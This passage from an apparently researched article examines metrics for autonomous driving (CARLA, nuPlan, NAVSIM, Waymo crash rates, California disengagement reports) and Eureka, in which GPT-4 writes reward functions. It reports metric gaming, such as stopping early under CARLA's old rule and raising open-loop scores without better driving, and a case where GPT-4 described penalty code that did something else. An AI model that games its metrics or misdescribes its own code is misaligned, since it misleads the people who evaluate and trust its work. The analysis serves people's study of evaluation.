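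Zimmerlin and colleagues had proposed another fix, which bases the penalty on infractions per kilometre so that the score rises in proportion to the distance completed. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) adopts it for long routes. Under the earlier formula, scores depend heavily on route length. Zimmerlin and colleagues' system scored about 1 on the long routes but 84 on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 CARLA routes of about 150 metres with one difficult scenario each. The long routes contain around 100 scenarios each, so the penalty factors multiply to nearly zero.

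### Distance from a human drive

Simulated streets differ from real ones in appearance and traffic, so many researchers prefer to test on recordings of real drives. The simplest score is the distance between the path the system plans and the path the human driver took. This is *open-loop* evaluation, because the plan never controls a car. In *closed-loop* evaluation, the system drives in a simulator, and its mistakes affect the situations it faces next.

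Distance from the human's path is a poor measure because there is often more than one good path. Suppose the town car comes up behind a delivery van, and the human driver in the recording waited three metres behind it. A plan that safely overtook the van might end 30 metres from where the human stopped, while one that crept forward and hit the van would end only three metres away. The distance measure would rank the collision well above the overtaking.

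A system can even do well on this measure without sensing the road. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) found that the car's own status, such as its speed, dominated results on nuScenes, a popular set of recorded drives. AD-MLP, a small network that receives the car's current and past motion but no camera images, could match the best systems. About 75% of the nuScenes scenes involve simple straight driving, where continuing as before is nearly always close to what the human did. Many systems also received a direction command derived from the end of the human's path, which revealed part of the answer. Zimmerlin and colleagues report that AD-MLP had a success rate of 0% in closed-loop tests on Bench2Drive, meaning it completed no route without an infraction.

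nuPlan, which turns 1,300 hours of recorded driving into 15-second tests, provides the best evidence of how far open-loop and closed-loop evaluation diverge. Its open-loop score measures errors in position and heading over eight seconds, and falls to zero if they are too large. Its closed-loop score is a weighted average of progress, safe distances, keeping to the speed limit and comfort. Collisions that are the car's fault, leaving the road, driving the wrong way and failing to make progress reduce that average, often to zero. The other vehicles either repeat their recorded movements or react to the car.

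*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) evaluates several planners on all three tests, each scored from 0 to 100.

| Planner | Open loop | Closed loop, replayed traffic | Closed loop, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM (rules for following a lane and the car ahead) | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 64 | 73 | 72 |
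| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid (rules and learning) | 84 | 93 | 92 |
| Replay of the human drive | 100 | 94 | 80 |

PDM-Open had the best open-loop score of any planner, although its only inputs were the car's own motion and the centre line of the route, so it had no information about other road users. In one test it predicted the lane that the human had chosen, but when it drove the car, its small errors accumulated and it left the road. IDM took a different lane from the human and drove safely, so it had a low open-loop score and a high closed-loop one. When Dauner and colleagues cut IDM's maximum acceleration to a tenth of its original value, its open-loop score rose from 38 to 48, but its closed-loop score with reactive traffic fell from 77 to 54.

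PDM-Hybrid shows how easily the open-loop score can rise without any change in driving. The simulator's controller uses only the first two seconds of a plan, so Dauner and colleagues left those to PDM-Closed and had a neural network adjust the rest to resemble a human drive. This doubled PDM-Closed's open-loop score from 42 to 84. The 2023 nuPlan competition averaged all three scores, and an early version of PDM-Hybrid won it against 24 other teams. Dauner and colleagues acknowledge that the open-loop gain did not change the driving, and they advise against using open-loop scores as the main measure of planning.

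The closed-loop scores have weaknesses too. The reactive vehicles follow a version of IDM, and *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) notes that this may favour IDM as a planner. IDM also leads the learned planners when traffic is replayed, but by only three points. PDM-Closed chooses among candidate paths with a formula that closely resembles the official score, so it is partly optimising for the test. It also never changes lanes, yet it scores 93 and matches or beats a replay of the human drive, so the score probably misses something that matters on a real road.

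### The NAVSIM score

NAVSIM combines real camera images with a very short simulation. The system sees a recorded scene and plans the next four seconds once. A simple simulator then moves the car along the plan while everyone else repeats their recorded movements. The paper that introduced the benchmark, *NAVSIM* (2024), scores each scene from 0 to 1 with the formula

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 C) / 12.

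PDMS stands for Predictive Driver Model Score, after the planner PDM-Closed, which uses this kind of score to choose its path. The terms are:

- NC (no collision) is 0 if the car causes a collision with a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and otherwise 1.
- DAC (drivable area compliance) is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area and otherwise 1.
- EP (ego progress) is the distance covered along the route, as a share of what PDM-Closed estimates that a car could safely cover.
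- TTC (time to collision) is 0 if at any point the car comes too close to a collision, assuming that it keeps its speed and heading, and otherwise 1.
- C (comfort) is 1 if the acceleration, and the rate at which it changes, stay within fixed limits.

A zero in either of the first two terms makes the whole score zero, while the other three terms can compensate for each other. A car that stands still at a safe distance scores (0 + 5 + 2) / 12, or 0.58. A collision with a road user scores 0, and one with a traffic cone scores at most 0.5. NAVSIM therefore passes the parked-car test that most of the published rewards failed.

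The weights still produce debatable rankings. Suppose Quick always covers the full reference distance and Smooth covers 80% of it. Smooth then loses a twelfth of a point in every scene, while Quick loses two twelfths only in scenes where it brakes hard. If those are fewer than half of all scenes, Quick has the higher average despite the hard braking. *NAVSIM* took the weights from an earlier competition and reports that equal weights would have left the top three entries of its 2024 challenge in the same order. This is somewhat reassuring, but it covers only three strong entries.

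The paper also checked whether a four-second simulation is enough by scoring 37 rule-based and 114 learned planners with PDMS and with nuPlan's closed-loop and distance-based scores. PDMS agreed with the closed-loop score better than the distance-based score did, both overall and within each of the five types of planner. But nuPlan's closed-loop score consists largely of the same terms as PDMS. The agreement therefore shows that a simulation can predict the result of one that takes more computation, but not whether either formula identifies good driving.

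NAVSIM dealt with the nuScenes problem by removing easy scenes. Across the full recordings, a car that kept a constant speed and heading scored 79 out of 100, while the human drivers scored 91. The designers removed every scene in which this simple car scored above 80 or the human scored below 80. On the remaining test scenes, the simple car scored 21, a network given only the car's motion and navigation goal scored 66, and systems with cameras scored about 84.

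### The extended NAVSIM score

*NAVSIM* itself listed gaps in PDMS, including the absence of any term for traffic lights or stop signs. *Hydra-MDP++* (2025), which trained a driving system to predict such scores, found that the existing terms missed enough of driving to risk unsafe behaviour. It added terms for traffic lights, lane keeping and a further kind of comfort. The second version of NAVSIM, also from 2025, has all of these and one for driving direction:

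The Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS) multiplies four scores by a weighted average of five others. The four multipliers are no at-fault collisions (NC), drivable area compliance (DAC), driving direction compliance (DDC) and traffic light compliance (TLC). The average covers ego progress (EP), time to collision (TTC), lane keeping (LK), history comfort (HC) and extended comfort (EC), so EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 LK + 2 HC + 2 EC) / 16.

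*DriveVLA-M0* (2026) explains most of the new terms. DDC falls to 0.5 or 0 for driving against traffic, and TLC is 0 for running a red light. LK is 0 if the car stays too far from the middle of its lane for too long, except at intersections, where the recorded lane markings may be unreliable. HC and EC measure smoothness, and EC is 0 when plans made moments apart imply clearly different accelerations.

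The lane-keeping term rewards a habit, a practice that Knox and colleagues criticised in published rewards. The extended score partly addresses this by using the human driver as a reference. According to *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026), a term counts as 1 whenever the human in the recording also broke that rule. A car that swings wide around a parked van loses no points if the human did the same, but it may lose points if the human waited behind the van. A system also loses no points for running a red light if the human ran it. The filter therefore brings back a mild version of the assumption that the recorded drive was the right one.

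The second version also addresses a limitation of scoring a single four-second plan, which is too short for errors to accumulate. In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) generate synthetic camera views in advance for positions near the original path, with varied headings and speeds. The system plans first from the real images and then from these views. Views closest to the endpoint of its first plan get the most weight, and the final score is the score on the real images multiplied by the weighted average of the scores on the synthetic views. If a system scores 0.9 on the real images, then 0.8 on a view with weight 0.7 and 0.4 on one with weight 0.3, its final score is 0.9 × (0.56 + 0.12), or about 0.61. Cao and colleagues report that this method explains 80% of the variation in closed-loop results (R² = 0.8), compared with 70% for the best earlier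 open-loop method.

Scores on the first version have nearly reached the human figure. The best camera systems scored 84 in the 2024 paper, and *Driving on Registers* (2026) reports 94.6, against 94.8 for the human drivers. The selection of scenes guarantees that the human drivers have perfect marks for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and keeping safe gaps, since failing any one of these would have pushed the human's score below 80 and removed the scene. The human drivers lose nearly all their points on progress, where they average 87.5 because PDM-Closed would have driven further. The new system scores higher on progress, at 91.6, but lower on collisions and safe gaps. A future system could therefore beat the human score by driving a little faster, without becoming as safe.

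### Cost, repeatability and repair

Despite these faults, a written score has practical advantages. NAVSIM's 2024 challenge scored 463 entries from 143 teams in about two months. The same plan always gets the same score, whereas CARLA results vary between runs. Zimmerlin and colleagues saw an identical system's score vary by more than one point when the best entries scored below seven.

A common score also lets researchers compare systems from groups that previously used different tests. On NAVSIM, a system that took one day to train on a single graphics processor scored 84.0, the same as one that took three days on 80 processors. Researchers had developed the first on CARLA and the second on nuScenes, so nobody had compared them directly before. Other groups can also adopt a published formula without asking permission. The Autoware Foundation, which maintains open-source driving software,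 has done this with the extended NAVSIM score.

Anyone can also check the formula. Zimmerlin and colleagues showed with a short derivation why stopping early could raise a score, and CARLA changed the rule within months. Because CARLA's result files list every infraction, a team can recalculate an old run's score under the new formula, though a run that stopped early on purpose would have to be driven again. Each change makes older results harder to use. CARLA advises against comparing scores from before and after its change. NAVSIM's organisers had to correct an error in the human filter of the extended score, and *DriveFuture* (2026) marks results from before that correction with an asterisk because they were calculated differently under the same name.

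## Crash and disengagement rates on public roads

The CARLA, nuPlan and NAVSIM scores are proxies for how well a car drives on real streets. Companies and regulators also measure real driving directly, by counting deaths, injuries, crashes and takeovers by safety drivers. Crash rates are closer than any simulator score to what people want from a self-driving car. But serious crashes are so rare that measuring their rate takes millions or billions of miles, and a designer may want to score dozens of policies during training. Most of those policies would also be too dangerous to test on public roads.

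### Miles needed to measure a rare event

Suppose a car has a constant probability λ of causing a death in any given mile. The probability that it drives n miles without a death is

(1 − λ)ⁿ ≈ e^(−λn).

After n miles without a death, the 95% upper bound on λ is the rate at which such a clean record would have had only a 5% chance. Setting e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives

λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car's death rate is no higher, its developer needs about 275 million miles (3 / 0.0000000109) without a death. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

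Even a car twice as safe as a human driver would probably fail this test. Human drivers average three deaths in 275 million miles, so the car would average 1.5 and have only a 22% chance of none. A single death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a car must be driven to estimate a rate to within 20%, and how far to show that it is 20% safer than human drivers.

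| Goal | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the human rate, with no events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a 20% improvement | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The precision of a rate estimate depends on the number of events observed, regardless of the distance driven. Estimating a rate to within 20% with 95% confidence requires (1.96 / 0.2)², or about 96 events. At the human fatality rate, 96 deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles. Crashes of any kind are far more common than deaths, so their rate is much quicker to measure, but most crashes do little harm.

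The blog Driverless Future argues that Kalra and Paddock's calculation should count fatal crashes instead of deaths, which raises the distance needed from 275 million miles to 291 million. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, raises the more basic objection that Kalra and Paddock treat mileage as the only evidence about the car, although a developer has usually done a great deal of engineering and testing before the first public mile. A more realistic calculation would estimate how much the driving adds to the confidence justified by this earlier work. That could reduce the distance needed, but only to the extent that the earlier evidence is trustworthy.

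### Comparing two versions of the software

Kalra and Paddock kept their estimates low by treating the human rate as a known constant. A designer choosing between two versions of a driving system has to estimate both rates, which takes more miles. If version A has rate a and version B has rate b, and both drive the same distance, then the distance each needs is approximately

n = 6.2 × (a + b) / (a − b)².

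The 6.2 comes from requiring 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, as in the last row of the table. If A has the human death rate and B is 20% safer, each version has to drive about 25 billion miles.

Even comparisons based on more frequent events, such as injury crashes, can require hundreds of millions of miles. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its cars. Detecting a 20% reduction in that rate would take about 415 million miles on each of the old and new versions. Waymo's whole fleet had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. If the new version halved the rate, 55 million miles on each would be enough. Waymo drives millions of miles a week, so it could make that comparison within months, but that is too slow for a training process that tries one reward function after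 another.

Waymo decides whether to release new software using simulation, other tests and a structured safety argument. It uses crash statistics only after release, to check that process. Most of its published comparisons combine the miles from all software versions, because each version alone has too few.

### Miles per disengagement

Safety drivers take over from test cars much more often than the cars crash, so estimating a takeover rate requires far fewer miles than estimating a crash rate. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has published takeover figures in its annual reports for years, under the name *disengagements*. The DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) describes a disengagement as a time when a human driver had to take control because of a technology failure or a safety concern. Dividing test miles by disengagements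 gives miles per disengagement, which is easy to mistake for a ranking of companies.

Disengagement totals combine different reasons for a takeover, so a hardware fault counts the same as a driving error. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, reports that in an early filing by Google, 272 of 341 disengagements were failures of the technology, a category that included broken wires and odd sensor readings. Drivers initiated the other 69 for safety reasons.

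The number of disengagements also depends on the safety driver. Suppose the same software drives 10,000 miles with each of two drivers, and each meets 20 situations that look dangerous, two of which would end in a collision if the driver didn't take over. A cautious driver takes over all 20 times, which gives 500 miles per disengagement and no collisions. A more relaxed driver takes over five times but misses one of the two real dangers, which gives 2,000 miles per disengagement and one collision. The software therefore has a worse disengagement rate but a better crash rate with the cautious driver.

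A company could improve its disengagement rate without improving its software, by telling drivers to wait longer before taking over or by testing on easier roads. Waiting longer would also make testing more dangerous. Developers can partly correct the rate by analysing each takeover afterwards to estimate what the car would have done on its own, but the estimate depends on their model of how other road users would have reacted.

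The DMV said in its announcement for the 2024 reports, which SCVNews reprinted, that they were not designed for comparing companies. People compared them anyway, and Consumer Watchdog used the 2025 reports to criticise Nuro, which recorded 244 disengagements in 157,561 miles, or one every 646 miles. That was up from 103 disengagements the year before, but the count alone doesn't show whether the software got worse or Nuro tested it in harder places.

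The reports also covered only a small part of the driving. The California DMV (2026) counted just over 9 million miles under testing permits in the year to November 2025. Waymo drove about 3.3 million of those miles, but its paid service in California, most of which falls outside those permits, has covered many times that distance. The California Legislature's *AB3061*, a 2024 bill, cited this gap as one reason to change the law, along with inconsistencies between companies' reports to the state and their reports to federal regulators.

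### California's new rules

California adopted new autonomous vehicle rules on April 28, 2026, and is phasing some of them in. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies have to report system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking, collisions and miles travelled.

The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines a system failure as a malfunction that prevents the automated system from reliably doing its part of the driving, including when the system still works but performs worse than it should. A nervous safety driver taking over from a system that is working properly doesn't meet that definition. In a draft of the companion rules, *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, system failures appear to replace disengagements for cars that need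 a person ready to take over. Companies seeking to deploy cars that don't need such a person would report immobilisations instead. Both groups would report hard braking, as well as collisions that caused injury, death or more than $1,000 of damage.

These events depend less on a safety driver's temperament, and a regulator can count most of them in a car with nobody at the wheel, but they are still proxies. A car may brake hard because it noticed a cyclist too late, or because a child ran into the road and braking hard was the right response. A fitness function with a large penalty for hard braking would lower the car's score equally in both cases.

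The rules also require at least 50,000 miles of testing at each stage for ordinary cars, first with a safety driver and then without one. By the 3/n rule, 50,000 miles without a crash only show that the crash rate is below 60 per million miles, about 32 times the rate of reported crashes for human drivers. The requirement can therefore expose a very bad system but can't establish that a system is as safe as a person. Companies must also submit a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the car poses no unreasonable risk.

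### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has by far the largest public record of driving without a human at the wheel, with 271 million miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares its crashes with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas, regardless of fault. It excludes freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. For injury crashes, it also raises the human figure to account for an estimated 32% that go unreported.

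On this basis, Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 that human drivers would have had. They also had 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed. The reduction in injury crashes varies a good deal by crash type.

| Type of injury crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
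| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Involving a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Front-to-rear collisions make up almost half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes. They include cases where another driver hit a Waymo car from behind, so they are an imperfect measure of Waymo's driving.

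The comparison depends heavily on the choice of human benchmark. Kalra and Paddock's national figure was 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, or 0.77 per million. Against that, Waymo's 0.67 would look like a reduction of only 13%. But the national figure includes quiet rural roads and freeways, omits unreported injuries, and counts injured people, whereas Waymo counts vehicles involved in injury crashes. The choice of unit alone can double a rate. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, the rate is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles.

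Waymo collected and analysed these numbers itself, but it publishes the underlying data, and its researchers have described the method in peer-reviewed papers. One paper covered about 56 million miles and found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) has also independently checked Waymo's crash rates. Its researchers reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that a person would typically have reported to the police. The IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure.

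The independent results varied more across cities. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because only Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage.

Both comparisons use the whole population of human drivers, including drunk, tired and distracted ones. This is the right benchmark for judging whether the cars have made streets safer, but it doesn't show how the cars compare with a sober, attentive driver. Waymo's comparison also can't adjust for time of day, and the cities it covers get little snow.

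Waymo considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant comparison of deaths and does not report them separately. It groups them with serious injuries, and its figures for the combined category imply about three crashes against an expected 58. That is strong evidence of a large reduction, but three crashes are far too few to rank two versions of the software.

### Rare crashes in short clips

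Human raters don't remove the need for this mileage. At 25 miles per hour, a half-minute clip covers about a fifth of a mile. At the human rate in Waymo's cities, a rater would have to watch about 1.3 million such clips, or more than a year of continuous video, to see one injury crash on average. At Waymo's rate, it would take about 7 million clips. The difference between those rates is large and matters a great deal to pedestrians, but raters couldn't detect it from a few hundred clips.

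Suppose Smooth, the gentler of the two town cars, hits a pedestrian once every 100,000 miles, while Quick hits one every million miles. Raters who watch ordinary clips will probably still prefer Smooth, because they see Quick's hard braking and almost never see a collision. Recruiting more raters would make the ranking more precise but wouldn't correct this error. Designers face the same difficulty when they check a reward function's indifference point against people's choices.

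Human raters can notice warning signs that crash counts miss, such as a car that follows too closely or slows late for a crossing. But a rater's sense of danger is also a proxy for crash risk, and anyone relying on it first has to check it against real crashes.

Researchers can also stage rare situations. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced the human drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Raters could compare how two policies handle the same reconstructed scenes. But the scenes only include crashes that people have had, and new software may fail in other ways. To estimate risk from the raters' choices, a designer would also need to know how often each situation occurs, and that frequency has to come from real-world driving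 data.

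## Eureka: a language model that writes rewards for a given metric

A designer can't score dozens of driving policies during training by counting real crashes, because crashes are too rare. Many simulated robot tasks are much easier to score, because one line of code can check whether a finished policy works. Eureka, built by Ma and colleagues, uses such a check as its fitness function F and has a language model write the reward functions. Hazra and colleagues object that a designer who can write a good F could write a good reward just as easily, which would make Eureka mostly unnecessary. Their objection is wrong for most of the robot tasks in Ma and colleagues' experiments but largely right for driving.

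### How the search works

Eureka gives the language model a short description of the task and part of the simulator's source code. The code shows what a reward function can use, such as joint angles and the positions of objects. The model also gets general advice on writing rewards, but no examples for the task. Ma and colleagues used GPT-4.

A search repeats four steps five times:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions in Python.
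2. A standard learning algorithm trains one policy on each function that runs without errors.
3. F scores each policy, and Eureka picks the reward function whose policy scored highest.
4. Eureka sends that function back to GPT-4 with statistics from the training run and asks for improved versions.

Writing 16 functions at a time guards against faulty code. Even if each function had an 80% chance of failing to run, all 16 would fail only about 3% of the time (0.8¹⁶ ≈ 0.03). A full search covers up to 80 reward functions, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, so one task could involve 400 trained policies. Each search took less than a day on eight graphics processors.

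Eureka needs the training statistics because F can show that a policy failed but not which part of the reward to change. It records the value of every component of the reward at regular points during training, along with F. Eureka instructs GPT-4 to rescale, rewrite or drop any component that hardly changes, because the learning algorithm is failing to improve it. If the success rate stays near zero, GPT-4 should rewrite the whole function. When Ma and colleagues sent back only the values of F, the average score on the nine tasks from Isaac Gym, a robot simulator, fell by 28.6%, and the loss was larger for more complex robots.

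One of these tasks is to turn an object in a simulated hand to one target orientation after another. In one search, GPT-4's first reward depended only on how close the object was to its target, and the policy's score, which counts targets reached in a row, peaked at 9.29. GPT-4 then added what it described as a penalty for spinning the object too fast, and the score rose to 10.43. But the code does not do what the description says. When the object's rotation speed ω is above 5, the penalty is

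e^(−10(ω − 5)),

and otherwise it is 0. It is therefore largest just above the limit and shrinks as the object spins faster, from 0.37 at a speed of 5.1 to 0.00005 at a speed of 6. Eureka still counts the new function as an improvement, because it judges rewards only by F. Each score comes from a single training run, so the gain may also be partly luck.

### Results on 29 tasks

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on the nine Isaac Gym tasks and on 20 tasks for a pair of simulated hands, such as opening a bottle or throwing an object from one hand to the other. They compared its rewards with those written by the researchers who designed the tasks. According to their summary, Eureka did better on 83% of the tasks. In their detailed results, it matched or beat the researchers on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and on 15 of the other 20. That is 24 of 29 tasks, or 83%, so the figure in the summary seems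 to include ties.

The average improvement over the experts was 52%. For the Isaac Gym tasks, where F has different units in each task, this figure uses a normalised score:

(Eureka − Sparse) / |Expert − Sparse|.

Each term is the value of F that a policy reaches after training on that term's reward, and Ma and colleagues call training on F itself "Sparse". A score of 0 means Eureka's reward worked no better than F, and a score of 1 means it worked as well as the expert's. Ma and colleagues limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging because a few tasks had extremely high scores.

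Eureka has an advantage in this comparison because its result is the best of five searches, all of which selected rewards by F, the metric used in the final comparison. The experts' rewards did not come from such a search. But the experts also have an advantage, because Ma and colleagues left the learning algorithm's settings unchanged, and those settings suited the experts' rewards.

The result also depends on the language model. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reran Eureka on seven of the Isaac Gym tasks for *RF-Agent*, which presents a rival system. Eureka's rewards beat the experts' on five tasks with OpenAI's GPT-4o and on three with the smaller GPT-4o mini, though one of those three wins was well within the margin of error.

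### Writing a test and writing a reward

Hazra and colleagues call Eureka's need for F a chicken-and-egg dilemma. They give driving and dexterous manipulation as tasks where a good F is especially hard to write. Their objection conflates two properties of a good F. A function can capture what the designer wants without being easy for a learning algorithm, or a person writing a reward, to use.

In the kettle task from Ma and colleagues' experiments, one hand holds a kettle, the other holds a bucket, and F checks in one line whether the spout is within 0.05 units of the bucket. The experts' reward for the same task combines the distances from all ten fingertips to the two handles with the distance from the spout to the bucket. Policies trained with this reward succeeded 11% of the time. The people who built the benchmark supplied both the test and the reward, so being able to write the test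 did not make it easy to write a good reward.

Ma and colleagues then started Eureka from the experts' reward. After one round of changes, the success rate was 91%. GPT-4 kept the same measurements but changed how much each one counted. Moving the spout closer to the bucket earned five times as much as before, and moving the fingers closer to the handles earned less than a third as much. Ma and colleagues suggest that experts usually know which measurements matter but are less good at combining them into a reward. One task is not enough to establish this, but Eureka also improved on the experts' rewards in every other task where they tried starting from them.

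Dexterous manipulation is therefore a poor example to support the objection. Even Hazra and colleagues' manipulation task, opening a door, has a simple test for success.

### Training directly on F

If a good F were also a good reward, the designer could train on it directly and would not need Eureka. Gao and colleagues have published scores for this baseline on individual tasks, as have Huang, Chang and colleagues (2025) in *Efficient Language-instructed Skill Acquisition via Reward-Policy Co-Evolution*, which describes a method that improves the reward and the policy together. The table compares policies trained on F with policies trained on the experts' reward. All numbers are values of F, so higher is better.

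| Task | What F measures | Gao: trained on F | Gao: expert reward | Huang: trained on F | Huang: expert reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged "ant" runs | Forward speed | 0.14 | 6.75 | 6.59 | 10.35 |
| Humanoid runs | Forward speed | 3.01 | 5.89 | 5.12 | 6.93 |
| Robot dog follows a set velocity | Minus the error | −2.05 | −0.03 | – | – |
| Drone hovers at a point | Minus the distance | −1.35 | −0.08 | – | – |
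| Arm opens a cabinet | Whether the drawer is open | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.0007 | 0.10 |
| Allegro hand turns an object | Targets reached in a row | 0.03 | 11.41 | 0.06 | 11.57 |
| Shadow hand turns an object | Targets reached in a row | 0.04 | 8.56 | 0.06 | 6.00 |

Training on F fails almost completely on the two hand tasks. An untrained hand almost never turns the object to within 0.1 radians (about six degrees) of its target, so nearly every run scores 0. The cabinet task has the same kind of F, but even training on the experts' reward rarely succeeds there, and in Gao and colleagues' runs the difference between the two is within the margin of error.

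Training on F comes closest to success in running, because F rewards every bit of forward movement. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the humanoid trained on F reached about three-quarters of the speed it reached with the experts' reward, and the ant reached about two-thirds. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the humanoid reached about half and the ant only 2%. The two teams probably used different training settings, since their scores with the experts' reward also differ. The result can therefore depend heavily on details of the set-up, even when F gives continuous feedback.

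The robot dog and the drone did badly, which is more surprising because they also get feedback at every step. *Video2Reward* (2024), which uses the same baseline, notes that F for the robot dog is already a shaped reward, though less refined than the experts'. Both fitness functions only subtract points, which may explain the failure. If a fall ends the run, a robot that falls at once loses fewer points in total than one that keeps trying and does poorly. Similarly, a car that loses points for waiting behind an obstacle may lose fewer by crashing if the crash ends the run.

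F did not work as well as the experts' reward on any task in the table, but training on F can be enough in easier settings. In the hungry-and-thirsty grid world, every algorithm that Booth and colleagues offered their participants could learn from the fitness measure alone. Balancing a pole on a cart is probably similar, because F is the time the pole stays up, which a program can reward with one point per step.

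### Limited learners

F may still be a correct statement of the goal despite these failures. A different reward can help only if the learner has limited time or computing power, because a learner without those limits would find the policy that maximises F, which by definition has the highest possible fitness.

Suppose the simulated town car has to make ten correct turns to reach the station, with three options each time. A car that chooses at random makes all ten correctly once in 3¹⁰ runs, or about once in 59,000. If F only records arrivals, the car gets no useful feedback until then, whereas a reward for each correct turn gives feedback in one run out of three. Scoring a finished policy with F is easier, because a car that has learned the route arrives every time, and a few runs are enough to confirm it.

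The same explanation fits Singh, Lewis and Barto's hungry creature, whose best rewards penalised thirst although its fitness did not. With unlimited experience, a learner could learn from hunger alone to drink, since drinking makes later meals possible. But the creature had a limited life and had to discover the connection by trial and error. A small penalty for thirst gave it immediate feedback, long before it could have learned from missed meals.

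The best reward therefore depends on the learner as well as the goal, as Booth and colleagues found when they changed the learning algorithm. A designer who switches algorithms may need a new reward but can keep the old F, so automating the search is useful even to someone who can write rewards by hand.

### Weights that F and the reward share

The objection is much stronger when F has to combine many attributes. Formulas like the CARLA and NAVSIM scores already cover progress, collisions and other parts of driving, and a simulator can measure most of these while the car is moving. Turning such a formula into a reward takes some work, but choosing the weights is harder, and a designer has to do that for F anyway.

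Suppose that Quick takes four minutes and jolts its passengers eight times, while Smooth takes five minutes without a jolt. Let the score be

F = −(minutes taken) − w × (number of jolts).

Quick scores −4 − 8w and Smooth scores −5, so they tie when w is 1/8. Smooth is better if avoiding one jolt is worth more than an eighth of a minute (7.5 seconds), and Quick is better if it is worth less. Eureka could find rewards that produce either car, but it would need w to choose between them, and searching more reward functions would not help the designer set w.

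A powerful search can also make a flawed F more harmful. Under CARLA's earlier scoring rule, Zimmerlin and colleagues' car could raise its score by stopping after about a kilometre. If Eureka had used that rule as F, it would have favoured any reward that trained a similar car to stop there. With 400 trained policies to choose from, it would have had a good chance of finding one.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that Eureka needs an F that people can easily define, and that some behaviour, such as running with a stable gait, is hard to specify mathematically. They add that many open-ended tasks may have no F at all, and that an existing F may not fully match what people want. Some of their own tests only approximate the task described. In the kettle task, the hands are supposed to pour water into the bucket, but F checks only the position of the spout, so a policy can pass without pouring anything.

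### A slower humanoid that people preferred

Ma and colleagues tested one case where F and human judgment might disagree. For the running humanoid, F measures only forward speed. They ran a version of Eureka in which GPT-4 wrote one reward at a time and a person's comments replaced the automatic statistics.

The first reward produced something like a series of forward squat jumps, so the person asked for running. The second produced a duck walk, with alternating legs but a very low torso. The person then asked for upright running, and the third reward made the robot hop on one foot. GPT-4's fourth reward left out the earlier penalty for a low torso, and the person asked for it back, so the feedback drew on the reward code as well as the videos.

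Ma and colleagues then showed 20 students two videos in random order, one of the humanoid trained with the fifth reward and one of the humanoid trained with the best reward Eureka had found using F. The students had not worked on the project, and their knowledge of reinforcement learning varied widely. A large majority preferred the humanoid trained with the person's comments, even though it ran somewhat slower. Ma and colleagues describe its gait as safer and more stable.

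This small test used one video of each policy, so it gives little evidence of how often people's comments produce a better result. But it does show that F can rank two policies in the opposite order from most viewers. It also shows why someone has to watch the behaviour. The final reward contains a penalty for jumping, but the code adds up the feet in the air across all the robots training in parallel, so every robot loses the same number of points whether or not it jumps. A viewer could notice a robot jumping without finding this error.

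### Highway driving with a simple success test

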